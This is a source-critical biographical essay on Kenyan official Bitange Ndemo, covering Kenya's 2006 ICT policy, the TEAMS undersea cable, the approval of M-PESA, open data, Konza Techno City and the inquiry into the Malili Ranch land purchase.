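# The career of Bitange Ndemo, Kenyan professor, ICT Permanent Secretary and ambassador

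## Education, teaching and appointment to government, to 2006

Bitange Ndemo (born 1959) is a Kenyan professor of entrepreneurship. He was Permanent Secretary, the top civil servant, of Kenya's Ministry of Information and Communications from 2005 to 2013, and later became ambassador to Belgium and the European Union. Kenya gained its undersea internet cable and its mobile money service during his years at the ministry. Much of the record of those years comes from his own extensive writing, but other people's accounts allow a fair amount of checking for the period up to 2006.

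### Training and first university career

Ndemo trained in finance before he turned to small business. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2021) lists a bachelor's degree in finance from the University of Minnesota (1988), a master's in management information systems from the University of St. Thomas, also in Minnesota (1991), and a doctorate in industrial economics from the University of Sheffield in England (2000). The Internet Governance Forum's *Mr. Bitange Ndemo*, an official profile from his time in government, instead lists the master's as an MBA, apparently from the University of Minnesota.

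His time as a financial systems analyst at Medtronic, an American maker of medical devices, is harder to date. His CV gives 1993 to 1998, which would overlap with five years of teaching in Nairobi, while his official profile places him at Medtronic in the "early 1990s". Ndemo told Samora, a Kenyan newspaper interviewer, in *Former Information PS Bitange Ndemo* that he came home in the early 1990s with training in the management of technology, found no employer who wanted it, and sold French beans for a while. The profile's earlier date fits that account better. He may have kept some link with the company after his return, but these sources do not show whether he did.

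The university dates are clearer, though they too come from the CV. Ndemo joined the University of Nairobi in 1993 as a tutorial fellow, a junior teaching post, and taught management information systems, statistics and management. He became a lecturer in 1995, chaired the Department of Business and Economics from 2002 to 2004, and became a senior lecturer in 2004. By then he was teaching entrepreneurship, management and research methods. He finished the Sheffield doctorate midway through this period, while he was a lecturer.

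Ndemo did qualitative research on very small firms. He published a paper on Maasai entrepreneurship in 2005. For *Assessing sustainability of faith-based enterprises in Kenya* (Ndemo, 2006), he carried out a pilot investigation in 2004, choosing eleven business programmes through church networks and interviewing the people involved. He wanted to know whether religious charities could support profit-making enterprises as an alternative to handing out relief, and how to measure success. Older beneficiaries did better because they were more motivated to build the business, while younger ones treated it as a step to something else. The charities helped by finding markets and providing small loans and training, but they did little monitoring or evaluation, which Ndemo thought was holding the sector back.

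For *Women entrepreneurs and strategic decision making*, Ndemo and Wanjiku Maina (2007) interviewed nine married women who owned and ran small businesses. Somewhat surprisingly, women whom poverty had pushed into subsistence trading had more say over their businesses than women who had started a firm to exploit an opportunity and whose husbands' income covered the household's basic needs. Most of the women lacked resources of their own and so depended on their husbands when making decisions. Both papers include warnings about their small samples, and neither supports a general claim about Kenyan business. They do show Ndemo's background when he entered government. He had studied small traders and church workshops, and telecommunications was new to him.

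### The office, and how a policy passed

President Mwai Kibaki appointed Ndemo in 2005 to work with a new minister, Mutahi Kagwe. Ndemo's predecessor, James Rege, was an electrical engineer. Ndemo recalls that on his first day, in his first ever media interview, a journalist asked what he would do about corruption in the sector, and he answered that he needed time to study the situation.

A Permanent Secretary ran the ministry under a minister, its political head, and was responsible for making policy and carrying it out. Ndemo compares the two posts to a chief executive and a non-executive chairman. The job also brought board seats. His official profile lists him on the boards of the Postal Corporation of Kenya, Telkom Kenya, the Kenya Film Commission and the Kenya ICT Board. By his own account, by 2008 he also sat on the board of the Communications Commission of Kenya (CCK), the telecommunications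 regulator. He was therefore at different times a director of the state telephone company, a director of its regulator, and the official in charge of policy for both.

Ndemo describes the ordinary route of a policy roughly as follows:

1. The ministry drafts a policy statement that fits the government's political programme and sends it to the cabinet.
2. If the cabinet approves, the ministry asks interested parties for comments, works them in, and returns the document to the cabinet for final approval. If no existing law can support the policy, a draft bill goes with it.
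3. The Attorney General's office checks for conflicts with other policies and laws.
4. A policy that needs a new law goes to parliament as a bill and then to the president for assent. One that does not need a law goes straight into the Kenya Gazette, the government's legal publication, and takes effect from there.

Ndemo estimates that all this takes from six months to ten years, depending on how much the sponsoring ministry and the cabinet care. Before the 2010 constitution, the president could bypass the cabinet and have a policy in place within a week. Ndemo writes that he and Kagwe used this power to get their projects through quickly, though he also calls it a double-edged sword.

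Step 2 of the list reflects the 2010 constitution, which made public participation a duty. A ministry had no such duty in 2005.

### The sector in 2005

The state-owned Telkom Kenya controlled the international gateway, the exchange through which calls entered and left Kenya. Calls abroad from the two mobile companies, Safaricom and Celtel, went through Telkom's equipment at Telkom's price. The government had already formally opened the market, but Ndemo complains that Telkom's control of the gateway made this largely meaningless, because any new firm had to buy its international connection from Telkom and pass the cost on.

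Prices at the time support his account. Telkom charged its fixed-line customers 90 US cents a minute to call Washington, according to Southwood's early 2006 trade report, *Kenya – legal VOIP begins to shake up the market and bring prices down*. Domestic calls were expensive too. According to a Daily Nation article that Grace Githaiga circulated on an industry mailing list, peak-time calls in early 2006 cost 35 shillings a minute (roughly 50 cents) between Safaricom customers and up to 50 shillings to other networks.

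High official rates created a business in avoiding them, which the industry called the grey market. An operator would carry a foreign call into Kenya over an internet or satellite link and hand it to the local network as a local call, keeping most of the difference in price. Ndemo writes that Telkom employees colluded with international cartels in this. Southwood gives his account decent independent support, mentioning Telkom staff "embroiled in call diversion". Southwood adds that the practice had made it hard even to estimate the size of the market; one operator guessed 50 to 70 million minutes a year. Ndemo also alleges that officials had shut out new broadcasters by improperly giving most radio frequencies to well-connected people and companies, but he is the only source for this here.

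According to an EastAfrican article that ran alongside Southwood's report, Telkom employed 18,000 people, lost between 3 and 5 billion shillings a year ($42 million to $69 million), and needed 27 billion shillings to modernise and pay off nearly 11,000 staff. Its one valuable asset was a 60 per cent stake in Safaricom.

Kenya's communications network was small. The *National Information & Communications Technology (ICT) Policy* (2006), from Kenya's Ministry of Information and Communications, lists 260,000 fixed lines and 3 million mobile subscribers in June 2004. Of 73 registered internet providers, 16 were active. The country's international internet capacity was 69 megabits per second, about what a single household connection can carry today.

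### Was there no policy?

Ndemo writes that he quickly realised the industry had no policy in place, and that strong vested interests had frustrated every earlier attempt to adopt one. The best independent test is the work of a political scientist, Warigia Bowman (2010), in *Governance, Technology and the Search for Modernity in Kenya*. Bowman carried out 65 interviews in Kenya between 2004 and 2006 and sat in on dozens of industry meetings. (Ndemo was one of her interviewees, so the two accounts are not wholly separate.)

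Taken literally, his statement is wrong. The government had issued telecommunications guidelines in 1997, parliament had passed a Communications Act in 1998 that created the regulator, and the 2006 policy replaced further guidelines from December 2001. But Kenya had lacked a single cabinet-adopted policy for information and communications technology (ICT) that covered computing, broadcasting and telephones. Ndemo is right on that narrower reading, and he acknowledges that he and Kagwe revised an earlier draft.

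The national ICT policy went through several drafts. The Computer Society of Kenya produced one in 1993, under President Daniel arap Moi, whose government distrusted computers as a threat to jobs and state secrets. Officials kept the drafts of that period secret, and rivalry between ministries stopped the work from reaching the cabinet. After Kibaki's election in 2002, the government published a draft for the first time, in February 2003. The cabinet did not act on it because it left out broadcasting, which then belonged to another ministry. In June 2004 Kibaki put ICT and broadcasting under a single ministry. The new ministry's *Draft National ICT policy document* (2004) is dated October and survives in a copy with edits by KICTANet, a network of civil society groups, companies and donors.

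The consultation that followed grew partly out of a scandal. In March 2005 Raphael Tuju, then the minister, dismissed the whole board of CCK and suspended its director, Sammy Kirui, whose job was protected by law. CCK had recently ordered Telkom to reconnect an internet company that was undercutting its call prices. It had also tried to license a third mobile operator, but Tuju refused. The news broke while the industry was meeting in a Nairobi hotel, and delegates there drafted a protest. A parliamentary committee condemned the dismissals, and Tuju had to reconstitute the board. The ministry then asked the public for comments on the draft policy. Volunteers ran an email discussion group for each policy area, and a small group of academics, business people and activists spent twelve hours in another hotel adding the results to the draft. They sent it to the ministry in mid-April 2005.

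Rege was still Permanent Secretary in March, so the drafting, and probably all of this consultation, came before Ndemo's appointment. The cabinet adopted the policy in January 2006 and the Gazette published it on 31 March. Bowman found that the government had accepted almost all the public's comments. The people who commented were a small, mostly Nairobi-based group of business owners, consultants and academics. Bowman says the Kenyan government had never before asked for comments on any policy, which seems too strong, since she also describes consultation over a poverty strategy in 2001.

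She concludes that Kenya was slow but unusually open. It adopted its policy three years after Uganda and Tanzania and six after Rwanda. She blames the delay mainly on Moi's distrust of technology and the weak leverage of foreign donors. She discusses vested interests mainly in the fight over licences, reporting that sitting politicians had money in the two mobile companies. Ndemo's explanation therefore fits the licensing dispute better than it fits the policy delay.

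Ndemo's part was still not negligible. An earlier draft had failed in cabinet in 2003, and this one passed within months of his arrival. Bowman, who is critical of the government's record, names Ndemo and Juma Okech, the director of e-government, as the officials most responsible for what it did achieve.

### The policy and the gateways

The 2006 policy committed the government to more competition in telecommunications and set out the types of licence available, including those for international operators and internet gateways. It allowed licensed operators to carry calls over the internet (voice over internet protocol, or VoIP), which had been in legal doubt. Licensed telecommunications firms had to be at least 30 per cent Kenyan-owned, with separate rules for listed companies. The policy also aimed to provide internet access to every secondary school by 2010 and every primary school by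 2015, and to increase mobile subscribers from 4 million to 10 million by 2015. The mobile target was modest, since there were already close to six million subscribers by the middle of 2006.

Telkom began to lose its hold on the country's internet gateway before Ndemo joined the government. Geist (2004), in *Kenyan Monopoly on Internet Backbone Struck Down*, reported in August 2004 that the Communications Appeals Tribunal had ended Telkom's gateway monopoly after a group of internet providers challenged the regulator's refusal to license a rival. CCK then licensed seven internet companies to offer VoIP, and by early 2006 two of them were selling calls to the United States at 20 and 25 cents a minute, compared with Telkom's 90 cents. By then Telkom had also introduced a prepaid VoIP card at about 21 cents a minute, undercutting its own main service.

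The mobile companies were the last to receive international gateway licences. In 2006 CCK's director general, John Waweru, announced a Gazette notice that would let Safaricom and Celtel connect their own international calls. *CCK to allow direct international calls*, a Reuters story carried by MyBroadband, reported that the public had until July to object. *Mobile operators granted gateway licences* (Omondi, 2006) reported the award that month. Issuing the licences was formally the regulator's job, although Ndemo presents the licensing as the ministry's work. He also writes that grey-market cartels sent death threats, that the licensing went ahead under heavy security, and that some journalists accused the ministry of destroying a national asset. The motive he describes is plausible given the money at stake, but the evidence for the threats is his own account.

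Prices fell sharply, though estimates differ. *Kenya grants new gateway licences while Sierra Leone threatens cuts*, in Developing Telecoms, reported that international calls from mobiles were 50 per cent cheaper. A later GSM Association study, also covered by Developing Telecoms, put the fall in Kenyan international call prices with liberalisation at around 70 per cent. The association's figure deserves some caution because it represents mobile operators, who gained from the change and were campaigning for it elsewhere. But the VoIP price lists, which show what companies actually charged, indicate a similar drop.

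In early 2006, calling a Kenyan mobile from a landline cost 37 cents a minute, more than a VoIP call to London. New operators needed the established ones to accept their calls at a reasonable fee, and Southwood found the established companies dragging out those negotiations. CCK commissioned a $1 million study of what the fees should be. Research ICT Africa's *2007 Kenya telecommunications sector performance review*, which covers the sector up to 2006, credited the regulator with bringing competition to most markets but found Telkom still dominant in fixed lines and only two companies in mobile. The third mobile operator, whose licence Tuju had blocked before Ndemo arrived, did not enter the market until late 2008.

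## The undersea cable and mobile money, 2005–2010

After the gateway licences of 2006, Kenya's international calls and most of its internet traffic still left the country by satellite. Over the next three years, Ndemo's ministry helped bring in an undersea cable and a mobile money service, both before Kenya had laws to cover them.

### Why East Africa was still waiting for a cable

A satellite link sends each signal almost 36,000 km up and back down again. This adds a delay of 600 to 800 milliseconds, enough to make conversation awkward. It was also expensive. AfriCOG's *Unlimited Bandwidth?* (2010), an inquiry by the Africa Centre for Open Governance, a Kenyan civil society group, put the price of satellite capacity at about $5,000 per megabit, and the government hoped that a cable would cut this to $100. (AfriCOG writes "megabyte", but the figure only makes sense as a monthly price for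 a connection of one megabit per second.)

Governments and state telephone companies in the region were already planning a joint cable, the Eastern Africa Submarine Cable System (EASSy), which would run up the coast from South Africa. Ndemo writes that 22 countries had spent six years planning it, and that their meetings had cost almost as much as the cable would. Both claims look exaggerated. AfriCOG dates the first feasibility work to January 2003, about three and a half years before Kenya decided to build its own cable. EASSy eventually cost $265 million, and the meetings are unlikely to have cost nearly that much.

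The delay did, however, stem from a real disagreement over prices. South Africa already had several cables, and its investors wanted high prices so that EASSy would pay for itself quickly. Kenya had none and wanted low prices to encourage growth. The Kenyans had good reason to worry, because the state operators that owned the SAT-3 cable in West Africa had kept prices so high since 2002 that many internet providers there stayed with satellite.

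Kenya's exit from the regional EASSy cable project was more abrupt than Ndemo's account suggests. The European Investment Bank announced in *Consensus on Eastern Africa Submarine Cable System (EASSy) project* (2006) that governments and other parties had reached agreement at a meeting Kenya hosted in Nairobi on 4–6 July 2006. The Kenyan cabinet approved a rival cable seven weeks later. Telkom Kenya kept a share in EASSy, so Kenya never wholly left the project.

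### Building TEAMS

By Ndemo's account, he persuaded Kagwe, who persuaded the finance minister, Amos Kimunya. The three then went to President Kibaki. Within three days they had a temporary policy document and a cabinet memorandum for The East African Marine System (TEAMS), a cable from Mombasa to Fujairah in the United Arab Emirates. The cabinet approved it on 24 August 2006 and told the regulator, CCK, to get it built.

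Ndemo had written a steering committee into the memorandum to speed up purchasing. Its members included the government's investment secretary, the heads of CCK and Telkom, and Robert Hunja, who ran the public procurement authority. This was clever, but it meant that Hunja was helping to arrange purchases that his office was responsible for checking.

Kenya had no policy on public-private partnerships, but the ministry did not wait for one. In November 2006 it signed up Etisalat, the Emirati telephone company, for 15 per cent of the project, then looked for local operators to share the other 85 per cent.

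The committee asked two firms, Tyco and Alcatel, for quotations to survey the route. The procurement authorities approved this restricted tender because few companies do such work. Tyco won, for $3 million according to Ndemo and $2.7 million according to AfriCOG. Ndemo says the purchase took one month, whereas an international tender could take six. AfriCOG's dates roughly support this, since the committee formed in January 2007 and the press had reported Tyco's contract by 12 March.

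In July 2007, CCK invited a handful of manufacturers to bid for the cable contract, which Alcatel-Lucent signed that December. The contract was worth $79 million, according to Converge Digest's *East African consortium selects Alcatel*. AfriCOG's timeline has $2 million, which must be a mistake. Ndemo writes that Kenyan procurement law had not anticipated undersea cables, so the project followed Emirati procedures under its agreement with Etisalat.

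To reassure the local investors, Ndemo gave them seats on a board and had them pay into an escrow account, which holds money until all sides have met agreed conditions. They were to pay 5 per cent first and the rest once they had signed the share agreements.

After violence followed the disputed election of December 2007, Alcatel wanted a guarantee that it would be paid. Parliament, which had to approve government guarantees, was not sitting. Joseph Kinyua, the Permanent Secretary at the Treasury, suggested that either Safaricom or CCK could provide the guarantee. Safaricom's chief executive, Michael Joseph, said he would need his board's approval, which Ndemo thought would be hard to get. CCK's board also had to approve, but Ndemo sat on it. He lobbied the other members one by one in a single evening, and they agreed. One member, Patrick Musimba, resigned shortly afterwards.

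Ndemo says the guarantee came a few days before the peace accord that ended the crisis, and that Alcatel's ships moved within days to begin laying cable. AfriCOG dates the guarantee to January 2008, when some work did start on the Emirati side. But laying at sea began more than a year later, in April 2009, according to the Daily Nation's *TEAMS begins laying fibre optic cables* (2009).

The guarantee is the hardest part of the story to defend. CCK was now developing the cable and guaranteeing its construction costs. It also licensed the cable's landing station, in January 2009, and TEAMS's private competitor, Seacom.

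### What the cable cost and what it changed

The cable reached Mombasa on 12 June 2009, as *Kenya gets undersea broadband fibre optic cable* (2009) reported that day. Commercial service began on 1 October, according to *The East African Marine System*, a page by the cable company, TEAMS. The cost rose from a planned $110 million (Engineering News, *The East Africa Marine System (Teams), Kenya*) to $130 million (Bizcommunity, *TEAMS undersea cable finally launched*, 2009).

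| Cable | Length | Cost | In service | Cost per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seacom | 13,700 km | $650 million | July 2009 | about $47,000 |
| TEAMS | 5,000 km | $130 million | October 2009 | about $26,000 |
| EASSy | 9,900 km | $265 million | July 2010 | about $27,000 |

The Seacom and EASSy figures come from AfriCOG, which found TEAMS the cheapest of the three per kilometre, but based this on TEAMS's planned cost and a length of 4,500 km. On the final figures, TEAMS cost about as much per kilometre as EASSy, the project Kenya had given up waiting for, but it arrived nine months sooner.

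Etisalat held 15 per cent of the cable and a Kenyan company, TEAMS Ltd, held 85 per cent. Within TEAMS Ltd, the government, Safaricom and Telkom Kenya began with 20 per cent each, and smaller operators held most of the rest. Four small investors missed a payment deadline in July 2009. Safaricom and Telkom took over their shares and increased their stakes to 22.5 per cent each, according to The EastAfrican's *Attention* (2009).

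By October 2010 many internet providers said they had cut the price of a megabit to about $600, from $4,000 to $6,000 before the cables. TEAMS was only partly responsible. Seacom had entered service more than two months before it, and EASSy had also opened by October 2010. Seacom would have ended the dependence on satellite without any government cable, and it had forecast a 70 per cent price cut on its own. TEAMS probably mattered most as a second seller, which made it harder for anyone to repeat what SAT-3's owners had done, and as a backup if the other cable broke. It also ended at Fujairah, so operators had to negotiate and pay for the onward link to Europe themselves, as Computerwoche's *TEAMS Kenya-Europe link forces rate issue* reported.

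Customers still complained, and the ministry was unhappy too. In early 2008 Ndemo had answered questions about TEAMS from John Walubengo, who relayed the replies to an industry mailing list in KICTANet's *Kenya in dilemma over transfer of Teams shares to private investors*. Ndemo said that operators would connect at Mombasa at cost and that profit would come from retail sales. This is more or less what happened, and the operators did not pass the savings on to customers. Ndemo threatened to cap internet prices, arguing that the state had built the cable with public money and sold it on at cost. The operators replied that they needed up to three years to recover their investment. They had also signed 25-year contracts for far more capacity than they could use, and expected to sell only about a fifth of it.

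Use therefore lagged well behind supply at first. As an example, Ndemo recalls promising at least 40 megabits to Erik Hersman, who was setting up a free workspace for young programmers (later the iHub), and directing Telkom to provide it. Telkom sent Ndemo an invoice for $200,000, which the ministry could not pay. Hersman eventually raised the money elsewhere.

### The objections and the inquiries

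Critics said that Kenya had abandoned a regional project, bent its procurement rules and handed a public asset to favoured companies. The article that started the KICTANet discussion detailed the last charge. It said the state had paid for the feasibility work, survey and financial advisers and carried the risk of construction delays, while the chosen investors would buy in at the nominal value of $110 million, just before the asset became worth much more. Walubengo asked Ndemo how the transfer would be made transparent. Ndemo answered that nobody could be forced to buy into TEAMS and that the financial arranger had set clear deadlines. Walubengo remarked that he had not got a straight answer.

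Ndemo says more than seven agencies demanded information, including the auditor general, the government's Efficiency Monitoring Unit, AfriCOG and the Kenya Anti-Corruption Commission (since replaced by the EACC). He recalls one investigator who refused to believe that anyone could lay a 5,000 km wire under the sea. The ministry spent close to $1 million copying documents for the agencies. Ndemo told a press conference that he would take full responsibility for any impropriety.

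AfriCOG's findings are the fullest available, and Ndemo himself calls its investigators' analysis sound and objective. AfriCOG concluded that the cable was urgently needed and the investment justified. But it found that the government had broken the communications law, which required a minister to direct CCK through written policy guidelines published in the Gazette. Ndemo attributes the success of TEAMS largely to open decisions involving many stakeholders. That describes the investors' experience reasonably well, but the public had little say and the project had no website.

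A new Privatisation Commission wanted the ministry to justify the share allocation. Ndemo argued that the privatisation law, in force only since January 2008, could not apply retrospectively. But the law expressly required the commission to take over sales already in progress, which weakened his argument. AfriCOG thought TEAMS probably fell outside the law anyway, because of the law's definition of privatisation. A three-member review team asked for a more transparent allocation. Ndemo says the commission finally approved the partnership after its chairman, a university colleague of his, explained the matter to the other members.

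The anti-corruption commission never published its findings, although AfriCOG asked for them at least four times. No finding of corruption against TEAMS has been published, but the commission, which was best placed to clear the project, has not publicly done so. Complaints from people in the industry also led the ministry to investigate, and the task fell to Ndemo, who had run the project.

Ndemo and his colleagues also concluded that the hostile coverage of TEAMS came mainly from anger over a Media Bill the government had introduced. Ndemo describes the bill as requiring the industry to regulate itself. Journalists saw it as an attempt by the state to control them, and such a law does let the state decide what counts as adequate regulation. Anger over the bill may well have made the coverage harsher, but AfriCOG and the Privatisation Commission had no stake in the bill and raised several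 of the same questions about the cable.

### How M-PESA got permission

*M-Pesa and the Role of the Entrepreneurial State in a Cashless Technology* (Rouse, Bátiz-Lazo and Carbó-Valverde, 2023) traces M-PESA to a 2004 grant of about £1 million from the UK's aid ministry, which Vodafone, Safaricom's part-owner, matched. The pilot in October 2005 let people repay small loans by phone. Users started sending money to each other instead, and Safaricom built the product around these transfers. A customer gives cash to an agent, often a shopkeeper, and receives the same value on the phone, which they can send to someone else or withdraw elsewhere.

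In Ndemo's account, Michael Joseph came to him in 2006 because the Central Bank of Kenya was unlikely to approve M-PESA without the ministry's support. Ndemo watched a demonstration and found M-PESA easier to use than Posta Pay, the state-owned Postal Corporation's money transfer service. He then approached the bank's acting governor, Jacinta Mwatela. She was wary because of Goldenberg, a 1990s fraud in which the bank had paid about $600 million to a company claiming export subsidies for gold. She declined to support M-PESA and advised him to do the same.

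Ndemo put his request in writing, and Mwatela sent four staff to a presentation. According to Ndemo, the bank then told his ministry to take responsibility for overseeing the service, and he accepted. He also hand-delivered a letter to Kinyua at the Treasury, who sat on the bank's board. He writes that if he had posted it, Kinyua would have passed it to an official to check against existing policy, and because no policy existed, the answer would have been no. Finally a new governor, Njuguna Ndung'u, declared the idea safe, and Safaricom went ahead.

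The Central Bank's version has much less of Ndemo in it. The Alliance for Financial Inclusion's *Enabling mobile money transfer* (2010), a case study produced with the bank, has Safaricom approaching the bank directly in August 2006. The bank asked for more information, and Safaricom sent a detailed plan for managing the risks in December. In January 2007 the bank's lawyers advised that M-PESA was not banking, for three reasons:

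- Customers exchanged cash for electronic value that they controlled at all times, and agents paid in advance for the value they handed out, so nobody was extending credit.
- The cash sat in a trust account at a commercial bank, and Safaricom could not lend it or spend it.
- Customers earned no interest on their balances, and Safaricom earned none on the pooled money.

The acting governor then issued a letter of no objection in February, allowing the launch on condition that Safaricom protect customers, guard against money laundering and keep records for the authorities. Safaricom sent monthly figures to the Central Bank. CCK, which licensed Safaricom as a phone company, deferred to the bank on financial matters. The case study mentions no oversight by Ndemo's ministry. Rouse and colleagues repeat the oversight claim, but their source is Ndemo himself.

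The best witness for Ndemo is Stephen Mwaura, a former head of the Central Bank's payments department. In CIO Africa's *The Father Of M-Pesa*, he says that his team drafted the letter and that Mwatela would not sign it until Ndemo "pushed Kinyua who pushed Mwatela". Mwaura was speaking thirteen years later and gives himself a large part, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate Ndemo's. His account supports the claim that Ndemo lobbied through the Treasury. It also means that Mwatela, the cautious acting governor, gave the permission, and that Ndung'u's arrival mattered less than Ndemo suggests.

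Other accounts give the credit to different people and institutions. Business Daily's *Joseph's M-Pesa dream that triggered Kenya's mobile money revolution* makes Joseph the central figure and describes Kagwe and Kimunya as guests at the launch on 6 March 2007. The ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, credits the Central Bank, CCK and the finance ministry for letting the service start without a formal framework. An Oxford University page introducing Ndung'u in *M-Pesa, a success story of digital financial inclusion* credits him with paving the way for mobile banking. The Central Bank checked whether the service was safe, and the accounts together suggest that Ndemo, who later joined Safaricom's board, was a useful advocate when the approval could have stalled.

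Safaricom had hoped for 300,000 M-PESA customers in the first year and got about two million. Banks protested that a phone company was doing banking business without meeting the obligations banks faced, and in December 2008 the finance minister, John Michuki, ordered an audit. M-PESA passed the audit in January 2009. Ndemo's staff had meanwhile drafted a bill on electronic transactions, and amendments to the communications law gave such transactions legal recognition. Parliament did not pass a payments law covering mobile money until 2011.

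### The Postal Corporation land, and the lesson Ndemo drew

The ministry's next attempt to move quickly failed. In 2009 the heads of two global companies told Kibaki that they would create 10,000 outsourcing jobs in Nairobi if Kenya provided at least five acres of land. Kibaki asked Ndemo to find it. The planned technology city at Konza was not ready, so Ndemo chose a Postal Corporation plot in an expensive part of Nairobi, which a government valuer estimated was worth 460 million shillings (about $6 million at the time).

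The anti-corruption commission suspected an unlawful sale and warned Ndemo that he could face charges. It insisted that the land go to the highest bidder. Ndemo feared that someone else would win it. The head of the public service, Francis Muthaura, ordered a sale at the valuation price, but the commission ignored the order and told Ndemo that it would hold him personally responsible. The Postal Corporation's managers refused to sign, and the deal collapsed. Ndemo says he later discovered that some of the corporation's employees were collecting rent on the plot from car dealers.

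All of this is Ndemo's account, and it is not entirely consistent. He says that his lawyers followed the law to the letter and that procurement law had no provision for selling land, but also that the law required a much more elaborate process for selling public land. If it did, the commission's objection had some merit. An open auction is also an ordinary protection when the state sells valuable property, whatever the motives of the people demanding it. Ndemo accepts some blame, writing that he dealt only with those at the top and ignored the middle managers who had to carry out the decision.

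He uses the three cases to argue that with new technologies, innovation comes before policy, so officials should take a measured risk, let a project start and revise the rules as they learn. Ndemo (2015), in *Political Entrepreneurialism*, had already credited Kenya's success to leaders who tolerated risk, but warned that corruption could undo it. The later version of his argument adds that a presidential order is not enough and that a policy needs some process and the support of the people it affects.

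M-PESA fits the argument best. The law came years after the service, but the Central Bank examined the risks first, set conditions and watched the results. TEAMS fits less well, because public money was at stake and the regulator gave up some of its independence to get the cable built. The land sale hardly fits. The outsourcing business was new to Kenya, but officials had abused sales of public land before, and the rules the commission wanted to apply existed for that reason.

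## Open data and Konza Techno City, 2008–2013, and the court cases that followed

In his later years at the ministry, Ndemo worked to open government data to the public and build a technology city. He faced criminal charges over the purchase of land for the city, but the courts stopped the case before trial.

### The open data portal

An earlier attempt to publish government data had mapped spending by the Constituency Development Fund, which parliament set up in 2003 to pay for local projects in every constituency. Members of parliament had a large say in how the money was spent. The map showed the money going to richer areas, and the map came down after politicians objected.

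A taskforce built the Kenya Open Data Initiative's portal with help from the World Bank. The portal opened in July 2011 with about 160 datasets, including results from the 2009 census, government spending figures, and information on public services such as schools and health facilities.

The 2010 constitution gave citizens a right to information held by the state, but parliament did not pass a law to implement it until 2016. Ndemo therefore had to persuade his fellow Permanent Secretaries to give him files. He had worked in much the same way on TEAMS and M-PESA. This approach was quick, but it made the supply of data depend on his own contacts.

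Later evaluations found that the portal was little used, updated irregularly and too dependent on one champion. These problems are probably connected. An official who had released a file as a favour to Ndemo had little reason to update it the next year, and people had little reason to return to a portal full of old data. Like the failed Postal Corporation land sale, the portal seems to have relied too much on people at the top, and Ndemo left government in 2013.

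### Konza, planned and built

Konza began as a proposed park for outsourcing companies and grew into a plan for a city, about 80 km from Nairobi on the road to Mombasa. In March 2012 the government created an authority to develop and regulate the site, according to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Konza Technopolis Development Authority Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2026). Press reports of the ground-breaking in January 2013 put the cost at $14.5 billion over twenty years and gave targets of 20,000 jobs by 2015 and more than 200,000 by 2030.

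Konza is far behind that plan. Mwanaspoti's *Konza Technopolis revenue falls 20pc despite rising investment* gives the official statistics for 2025. Total investment had reached 99.4 billion shillings (roughly $770 million), about 5 per cent of the original estimate, after more than half of the twenty years. Konza had 78 investors, and Safaricom and the Chinese company Huawei had both set up there.

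The national data centre is the busiest part of Konza, with 171 client organisations, up by more than a quarter in a year. But some clients were not paying their bills, and income from cloud services fell by 16 per cent. The number of land parcels leased fell from 33 to 21. Konza's total revenue for the year was 203 million shillings, a fifth less than in 2024 and very small compared with the investment.

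The roads and fibre-optic cables are in place, but People Daily's *Konza* calls the city "wired but empty". The authority's chief executive, John Paul Okwiri, more or less concedes this in The Standard's *'Sleepy no more'*, saying he will consider the project validated when he sees private developers' cranes at work.

Several of the newer plans have little to do with software or outsourcing. Textile production began in October 2026, with a target of 10,000 jobs, according to Njaaga's *Konza targets 10,000 jobs as textile production begins*. *Kenya to Establish First Biopharma Life Sciences Park at Konza* (Ngugi, 2026) reported that a planned medicines park was still at the feasibility stage a month later. The authority and South Korea's export-import bank have also discussed funding for a proposed media city, according to Telecompaper's *Konza Technopolis and Korea Eximbank deepen partnership*.

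Josephine Ndambuki, a manager at the authority, defends its progress in allAfrica's *Building the Foundation for Kenya's Next Technopolis* (2026). She argues that technology cities usually take twenty to forty years, and that South Korea's Daedeok, founded in 1968, did not become a recognised cluster until 2005. This is a fair reason not to judge Konza too early. But all her examples eventually succeeded, and one that was going to fail could look much the same after thirteen years.

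Ndemo left office the year construction began, so he bears little responsibility for its pace since then. The land was bought while he ran the ministry.

### Buying Malili Ranch

The fullest account of the purchase is a report in the Nation on the later trial of three ranch directors. Ndemo was not a defendant in that trial and had no chance there to challenge some of the evidence repeated below.

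In December 2008, Ndemo told one of his deputies, Henry Mungasia, to prepare a newspaper advertisement seeking 3,000 acres, explaining that the cabinet had made the decision. The ministry produced no tender documents beyond the advertisement. Three sellers responded. One did not let officials onto his land, and another asked for 400,000 shillings an acre. Malili Ranch Ltd asked for 200,000 and won.

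The ministry then bought 5,000 acres for 1 billion shillings (about $13 million at the time). The advertised 3,000 acres would have cost 600 million at the quoted price. The government did not advertise the larger area or amend the ministry's budget records to show the change. The ministry's chief procurement officer, George Mandanji, testified that Mungasia had told him the increase was "negotiated at a high level". He also said that the award letter went out two weeks before the tender committee signed its minutes, and that the instruction came from Ndemo, who said he was under pressure from other ministries.

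A more basic problem was that the ranch company was offering land it had already allocated to its members. The shareholders had resolved in 2006 to divide the land among themselves, and each had received a plot of 7.8 acres. The ministry sent its acceptance letter on 20 February 2009, a month before it received the results of the official title search. The shareholders had agreed to sell only 3,000 acres, but a group of directors approved the larger sale at a secret meeting.

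In June 2009 the government paid a first instalment of 400 million shillings to the ranch's lawyer. He passed 40 million to an agency company and 50 million to three ranch officials. Each member's plot was worth 1.56 million shillings at the sale price, but some members received about 1.1 million and others nothing. One member, Philip Muli Munyaka, learned of the sale when officers of the government's National Youth Service drove his workers off his plot.

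### The anti-corruption inquiry and Ndemo's reply

The EACC, the anti-corruption commission, sent its file to the Director of Public Prosecutions (DPP) on 2 April 2012. The Nation's *Ndemo under probe over ICT land* reports that the commission recommended charging Ndemo and the chief procurement officer with "careless failure to comply with the law relating to procurement". The commission alleged a procedural failure and did not accuse Ndemo of taking money. The DPP asked for further investigation.

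Ndemo replied that the cabinet had authorised 10,000 acres. The Ministry of Lands had valued the land at 200,000 shillings an acre, he said, so his ministry had settled for 5,000 acres, which it bought through a competitive tender. He added that the tender committee had been properly constituted and that no money had been lost.

His reply is strongest on price. The government paid what its own valuers had recommended, which was half of what the rival bidder wanted, and it still has the land. The commission's reported charge of direct procurement does not fit the first 3,000 acres well, because the ministry advertised publicly for land. It fits the other 2,000 better, because no other seller had a chance to bid for that part of the purchase. Cabinet authority for 10,000 acres, if it existed, would explain why the ministry felt free to buy more, but it would not make the tender for the extra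 land competitive. Such authority is also hard to reconcile with the evidence that Ndemo told his deputy the cabinet had decided on 3,000. The state may not have lost money, but the ranch's members did.

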